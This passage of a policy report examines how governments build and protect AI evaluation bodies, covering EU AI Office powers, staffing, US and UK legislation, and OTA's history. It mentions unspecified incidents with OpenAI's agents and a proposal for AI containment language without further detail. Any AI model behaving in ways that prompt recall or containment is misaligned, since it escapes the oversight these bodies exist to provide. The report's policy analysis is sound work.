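2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do the work and can ask for source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

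The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Draft procedural rules also let the Commission inspect model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The public terms of the British and American agreements include no access this intrusive.

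The office began with the mildest of these powers, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could "even recall AI models" where necessary. The Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

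The right is weakest before release, when evaluators most want access. The act covers models that a developer places on the EU market. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubted whether the act covered Anthropic's Mythos, which was not on general sale. The firm added that Anthropic could probably have relied on an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. None of the three powers gives the office a fixed number of days with each new model, as a pre-deployment agreement could.

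In spring 2026, the UK institute had tested Mythos with Anthropic's consent, while European authorities had "very little insight" into it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. This contrast isn't a fair test of the EU's law, because the Commission could not yet enforce it. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the Commission gained that power, so compulsion wasn't the direct cause of the offer. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* found it unclear which configuration of Mythos the agency had and what would happen if it found a serious problem.

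Formal powers are harder to take away than informal access because legislators have to weaken a law in public and persuade a majority. The White House interrupted British access with a request to two companies. The EU needed about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to amend the AI Act. That amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or later but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

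The Commission could also keep the law intact but enforce it timidly. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An AI Office that feared the same reaction might never order a recall.

### A right of access and the people to use it

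In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit therefore has at least 20 technical people, compared with about 100 at the UK institute. Other units in the office also have some technical staff, but the office is responsible for a much wider range of AI products than the institute.

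Outside estimates of the staff the office needs are far higher. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units, which had 72 in total.

The office has had trouble hiring for several reasons, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It was offering salaries equivalent to $55,000–$120,000, with low taxes. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Recruits must be EU citizens, and officials feel some pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people left for the UK institute in 2025, though one of the office's early safety recruits had come from there.

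The lead scientific adviser's post shows how slowly the office can move. Applications closed in December 2024. Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract other scientists. The Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, in August 2026, one day after enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

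The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings during 2027. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. The openings depend on a budget that the EU had not yet agreed, and the Commission reserved the right to cancel them. They include jobs for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists. An office with legal powers needs people to manage case files and defend its decisions, so it gets fewer testers from 40 recruits than the UK institute would.

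A right of access is worth much less without skilled staff. A law can guarantee an inexperienced team access to a model, but it can't help that team find the flaws that experienced evaluators would catch. It also can't ensure that officials learn of every problem. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

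The right still has some value to an understaffed office, which can hire outside experts to evaluate a model and require the developer to give them access. The office can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms. Because the right doesn't expire when people resign, a rebuilt team could use it without new negotiations. But someone inside the office has to choose good contractors and notice when a developer's answer is incomplete. A government starting from nothing should probably build its staff before it seeks a legal right of access, since the UK institute did useful work on Mythos with only its staff and the developer's consent.

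### Bills for the two bodies

Several American bills would give the center a basis in law:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provisions | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senators Todd Young (R) and Maria Cantwell (D) | Authorizes the center; creates testbeds with national laboratories | Reintroduced on February 26 |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Representative Ted Lieu (D) | Establishes the center within NIST | Introduced on April 27; sent to committee |
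| AI Security and Innovation Act | Representative Jay Obernolte (R) | Establishes the center within NIST; authorizes $20 million a year | Approved by House Science Committee on June 25 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan (D) | Authorizes $100 million a year for 2027–2029; has the center certify private auditors | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Sets federal rules for developing and deploying frontier models | Introduced on July 23; sent to committee |

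Obernolte's center bill made the most progress. The committee vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one of them, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

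The center bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have prevented few of the center's troubles that year. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the White House could still have pushed out Collin Burns. The director "may" publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, so officials could still have stopped the reports. The director would also gain a seat in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, but that wouldn't have helped in June, because the export controls on Anthropic's models didn't go through such a process.

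The bill also keeps testing voluntary. The center could not publish information that a developer supplied unless the developer agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. These limits should make companies more willing to share their models. But a cautious lawyer might read them as covering test results too, which would give developers a veto over the center's reports.

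Its pay provision would make more difference. The center could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president, whose official salary of roughly $290,000 is nearly 50% above the current ceiling of $197,200. Paying 15 people at the top rate would cost about $4.4 million a year, which the center could afford on a budget of $20 million but hardly on $10 million. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but withdrew it too.

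The section on the center would expire five years after enactment. A sunset clause lets Congress reconsider a body whose work may have changed completely, but it also allows opponents to close the center by letting the section expire.

Britain is further from a law. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the UK institute binding regulatory functions. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd made no commitment in her answer, and ministers still hadn't made one a year later. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had proposed a separate AI authority to coordinate regulators. His bill passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed at the election, and he reintroduced it in 2025.

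British ministers could copy the stronger legal protection given to the research agency ARIA. Under the 2022 act that created ARIA, ministers can't dissolve it by regulation during its first ten years. A government with a majority could repeal the act, but it would have to defend the closure in Parliament.

### A law without money

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get its own advice on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. By 1995 it had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million, more than $45 million in 2026 prices. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 reports and other studies, on subjects including nuclear war and lie detectors.

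Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink government. Their leaders wanted to begin with Congress's own budget, and abolishing a whole office made a better example than trimming several. Critics said the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took too long to produce reports and that other agencies could do the same work. Some conservatives also resented its skeptical 1980s studies of President Reagan's missile defense program. Amo Houghton, a Republican, led an effort to save the office, and the House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget provided money only to shut it down. OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

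Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still exists in law, but with no staff, office or budget. The act and OTA's bipartisan board had protected it from a hostile president, who had no authority over it, but not from the legislators who decided its budget every year. Its main customers, the committee chairs who requested its reports, had just lost their positions.

The staff scattered to universities, consulting firms, the National Academies and other parts of government, so Congress could no longer ask the same people about a new technology. Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists put the reports online, where anyone can still read them. At OTA the results outlasted the capacity, the opposite of what people who argue for standing evaluation teams would expect. The subject matter probably explains this, since a careful study of how nuclear weapons affect cities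 stays useful for decades, while a score for an AI model does not.

Rebuilding OTA's capacity took far longer than closing the office. In 2002, Congress gave the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, a small trial program in technology assessment. In 2018 the House rejected a proposal to give OTA $2.5 million. The next year a House committee proposed $6 million, but the final budget did not include it. In a 2019 study, the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen its existing agencies instead of reviving OTA. GAO opened a dedicated science and technology team that year with about 50 people, 24 years after OTA closed.

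The OTA case shows why authorizing $20 million or even $100 million a year might do little for the center. Authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, and a separate vote each year decides how much the center gets. If each budget decision carried an illustrative 5% chance of closing a body, its chance of surviving ten annual decisions would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If it faced only three decisions in those ten years, its chance would be about 86% (0.95³). A determined legislature can cancel a longer budget early, but it then has to take money away instead of not renewing it.

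Longer budgets also help with hiring. A manager with money for 12 months can't responsibly promise someone a four-year job. The AI Office's call for applicants depended on two budgets that the EU had yet to settle, one for 2027 and one for 2028 to 2034. The UK institute has a milder version of this problem with its additional £120 million.

### Where evaluators work and how easily they can be dismissed

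A standards agency such as NIST gives evaluators a technical reputation and colleagues who understand measurement, but little influence when the White House or a larger department disagrees with them. An ordinary ministry offers more political support, but its priorities change with its minister and often include promoting the AI industry. Promoting the industry is a difficulty for the AI Office too, because the Commission wants it to support innovation as well as enforce the law.

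An office close to the head of government gets quick attention while the leader is interested. The UK institute has benefited from that under Andy Burnham, but a later prime minister could ignore it or want more agreeable findings.

An intelligence service would probably protect staff and money best, because it can offer long careers, classified knowledge and a budget that few outsiders examine. But it would recruit only people who pass the strictest vetting, and it would publish little. A government could limit these drawbacks by dividing the work among agencies. Liu's article for the Federation of American Scientists proposes outside checks on the NSA's standards and asks that NIST publish the criteria for companies that receive early access. NIST's extra step would take time, but several agencies would then need expertise, so a change at one of them would do less damage.

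Rules on dismissal matter as much as location. The chancellor can't dismiss the chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, without the consent of a parliamentary committee. A similar rule for the director of an AI evaluation body would make it very difficult to remove a director after four days, as happened to Burns. The rule would be less useful for keeping junior researchers, who are more likely to leave for better pay than to be fired.

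Governments have tended to hire technical staff quickly at the expense of job security. The UK institute can bypass open competition to hire faster, but those appointments last 24 months. The AI Office relies on one-year contracts, and the US center's recent recruits start on probation. The 15 experts in Obernolte's bill would also be hired outside normal appointment rules. Each arrangement makes sense for a new body that needs people urgently. A body that is several years old could offer permanent posts to proven researchers and keep the temporary route for new arrivals.

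### When officials learn and when they leave

*Slackers and Zealots* (2007), by Sean Gailmard and John Patty, models why officials become experts. Learning about a policy area takes effort, civil service pay doesn't reward it, and the knowledge is of little use to other employers. Legislators can instead offer discretion, the freedom to shape decisions. "Slackers", who don't care about policy, gain nothing from discretion and so don't learn. "Zealots", who do care, will learn if their jobs are secure enough and they have enough real influence to make the effort worthwhile.

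In the model, neutral officials have no reason to become experts, so the officials who do and who stay are those with strong views. Legislators can therefore get expertise only by giving influence to people who may disagree with them.

Developers will pay well for much of what AI evaluators know, which violates one of the model's assumptions. Evaluators therefore have reason to learn how to attack a safeguard whether or not ministers listen to them. The model applies better to knowledge that only a government can use, such as how a department judges a weapons threat or what a minister needs to hear before a decision. If this knowledge takes a year to acquire, a researcher on a 24-month appointment has one year to use it. A permanent researcher in a team with 25% annual attrition stays four years on average, and so has about three years to use it. If officials ignored half of the permanent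 researcher's advice, the benefit would fall to the equivalent of a year and a half.

On this reasoning, the US center is likely to lose its knowledge of government faster than its testing skill, because officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, apparently with little help from the center. The UK institute's staff have more reason to learn how government works, since the National Cyber Security Centre and the prime minister visibly use their findings. Both bodies are also likely to end up with many people who worry about AI risks, because those people have the strongest motive to accept lower pay. A new government may see that as political bias, even if the tests are sound.

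*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, uses personnel records for millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. The researchers also found some evidence that managers one level down stayed longer, perhaps because departures had opened up better jobs.

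For evaluators, this predicts that senior people will leave in the first year or so after a hostile government takes office, even if nobody is fired. The effect would be hard to see in a small organization. In a group of six senior staff, if each had an illustrative 10% chance of leaving in a normal year and 15% after an election, the chance of losing at least one would rise from 47% to 62%. A single departure would therefore be almost no evidence of the cause. The center's record since 2025 fits the prediction only loosely, because its most disruptive leadership changes came in the president's second year.

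The prediction about deputies is more encouraging for the UK institute, which was losing several senior people in autumn 2026. Their departures give the next level of researchers a reason to stay, as long as the institute promotes some of them instead of filling every post from outside.

The next American president takes office in January 2029, and Britain must hold an election by August of that year. If Congress passed Obernolte's center bill in 2027, the law would still be in force when the new president took office. It would expire in 2032, when Americans vote for president again.
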